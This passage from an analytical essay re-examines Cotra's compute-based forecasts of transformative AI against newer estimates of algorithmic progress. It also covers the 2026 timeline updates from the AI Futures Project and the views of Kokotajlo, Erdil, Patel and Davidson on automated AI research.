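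- Algorithms: 1.18^1.25 = 1.23-fold a year

The product is 2.3. Population growth and slowly improving chips bring it up to about 2.5.

Alexander's growth rate of 3.6 can't be the average over Cotra's whole forecast, because effective compute would then reach 10^35 FLOP in about 2041, roughly ten years before her median. It could describe the early years, before spending slows down, or it may be a mistake, since the review gives the same number for Epoch AI's measured growth in physical compute alone. A rate of 2.5 better summarizes a forecast that runs to mid-century.

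The gap between 10.7 and 12 is less important, because using 10.7 instead of 12 delays the date for 10^35 by about six months. Crox starts from a direct measurement of the physical compute used in training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year. Alexander multiplies separate trends, which gives 3.6-fold growth in physical compute. Crox noticed that Epoch AI's trends don't quite fit together. Spending growth of 2.6-fold and a 35% yearly improvement in compute per dollar multiply to only 3.5-fold, well short of the measured 4.6, and the 35% is sensitive to the years chosen.

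The share of the old forecasts' error that came from algorithmic progress depends on the starting growth figure. If the forecasts assumed 3.6-fold growth, including a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms, the implied 2.8-fold growth in physical compute was not far off. If they assumed 2.5-fold growth, the implied growth in physical compute was only 1.9-fold, which was too low by about the same factor as the figure for algorithms. Starting from 2.5, correcting algorithms alone moves the date for 10^35 from 2049 to about 2035, and correcting physical compute alone moves it to about 2036, so algorithmic progress was still the largest single error, but only narrowly.

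Alexander also oversimplifies the correction in Astral Codex Ten, writing that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Those numbers alone gave late 2034. To get 2030, Crox also used a much lower training compute requirement, based on a rough guess about how much AI research the systems of 2024 could automate.

### How Cotra arrived at 30%

Cotra warned that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the required compute halved every 16 months across six networks released between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Programs that solve a standard set of optimisation problems had improved slightly faster, with the time needed on fixed hardware halving every 13 months over two decades.

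She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers couldn't work on one directly, as they could on narrow benchmarks like these, and because it might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. These reasons were sensible, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction. If she had kept the 68%, the date for 10^35 would have been about 2043 instead of 2049. The rest of the error came from the source. According to Astral Codex Ten, matching a 2012 image-recognition network was an easy task by 2019, with most of the obvious improvements already made, and progress at the frontier was faster.

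Cotra also capped the total improvement in algorithms by 2100 at two OOMs for the short-horizon anchor, three for the medium-horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor. At a threefold improvement each year, algorithms gain three OOMs in a little over six years. If gains on language models carry over to a transformative model, algorithms have therefore already reached the cap for the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight.

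Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised her for entering such inputs as single values instead of distributions. The spreadsheet included enormous uncertainty about the compute requirement but almost none about growth, which helps explain why it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. The blogger nostalgebraist had also complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, although his main target was the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

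### A 2026 model on the 2020 scale

Current estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold a year, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen so that the gap between them predicts the model's score as closely as possible. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, which show how much less compute a later model needs for the same capability. The scale includes reasoning models such as o1 and o3, so it captures skills learned through reinforcement learning, which a measure based on prediction loss would mostly miss.

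The following table converts a 10^26 FLOP training run in 2026 to the compute it would need with 2020 algorithms, the measure used for Cotra's anchors. It then assumes that physical compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the average rate from GPT-3 to that run, and that algorithms keep improving at the stated rate.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | 10^26 FLOP in 2026 on the 2020 scale | Years until 10^32 | Years until 10^35 |
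|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 7 × 10^28 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Sixfold | 5 × 10^30 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 would have reached only 7 × 10^25 by 2026, a thousandth of even the lower conversion. Growth of 12-fold a year would have reached 9 × 10^29, which is between the two conversions, so that rate describes the past six years reasonably well.

The sixfold rate favors earlier dates for TAI, but it also raises the estimate of the compute required. If developers can already train with the equivalent of 5 × 10^30 FLOP and have not produced TAI, the requirement is probably higher than that. A forecaster who uses the faster rate must therefore remove more of the low end of Cotra's distribution, which raises the median of the rest.

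There is also little reason to think that one rate holds at every scale. If the gains from data and model design in Patel and Han's small experiments multiply, they come to only about 1.9-fold a year, and a 2026 run of 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Results from such small runs may not carry over to frontier models, but a rate measured on frontier models may be just as unreliable for a run of 10^32 FLOP.

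Crox raises the possibility that algorithms don't act as a multiplier on compute at all. For example, a new method might be worth a factor of 10 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10^26. Tests on small models would then understate its value at 10^26 a hundredfold, and if the pattern continued, it would be worth a factor of 100,000 at 10^32. Converting to 2020 algorithms requires an estimate of how much compute it would have taken in 2020 to match a present model. For the best models, nobody has run the experiment that would show this, or could afford to.

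### Dates without a FLOP requirement

During 2026, the AI Futures Project relied less and less on anything like a fixed requirement. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

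The group had used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute for this milestone. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to rely on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the result doubles and extend the trend. If programmers worked twice as fast with AI, for example, the value would be 1. A tenfold speed-up has a value of 9, which is a little over three doublings away, so programmers would reach it in about 13 months if the value doubled every four months.

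METR then reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues take this to imply that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

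Several simple extrapolations support these dates. Extrapolating the recent trend in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work that AI does gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when Lifland and colleagues keep only the simulated futures in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

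The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company over a few months, and the full model takes METR's estimate as an input. Filtering can also mislead. When a model assigned a probability of less than 4% to what happened, the few simulations that survive filtering are those with unusually fast settings. If the real cause lies outside the model, those simulations may be fast for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

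### Cotra, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Patel

In November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, compared forecasts in *AI Timelines*. Each gave a median for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40 (2063). Erdil later recalled in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* that the three medians were spaced by factors of about three. A commenter on *AI Timelines* later thought that Kokotajlo had expected somewhat too much progress for 2024, but that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario.

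Three years later, Kokotajlo's date has hardly changed, and Erdil's has moved much closer to it. When both appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot. They differ most on whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives this a probability above 50%, and Erdil about 20%.

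Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). He had spent the previous year and a half arguing that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits how useful they are at work. On 6 November Cotra wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is a conditional statement about a trend, not her median.

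Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates this from the question of how soon AI will automate the research. He updates strongly towards earlier automation, but only moderately towards such acceleration afterwards. None of them is arguing about whether TAI takes 10^32 or 10^35 FLOP.

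Davidson's older model puts software progress close to the threshold between accelerating and slowing down. In the model, each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Suppose doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of research AI can do. If labour were the only input, each improvement would be slightly larger than the last, and progress would accelerate. If experiments matter as much as labour and the computing power for them is fixed, doubling the labour yields only about 0.6 doublings of efficiency, and progress slows down. Progress would then keep accelerating only if each doubling of efficiency added at least 1.6 doublings of research labour, which could happen if better algorithms made AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate with fixed computing power,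 because the company's computing power was growing at the same time.
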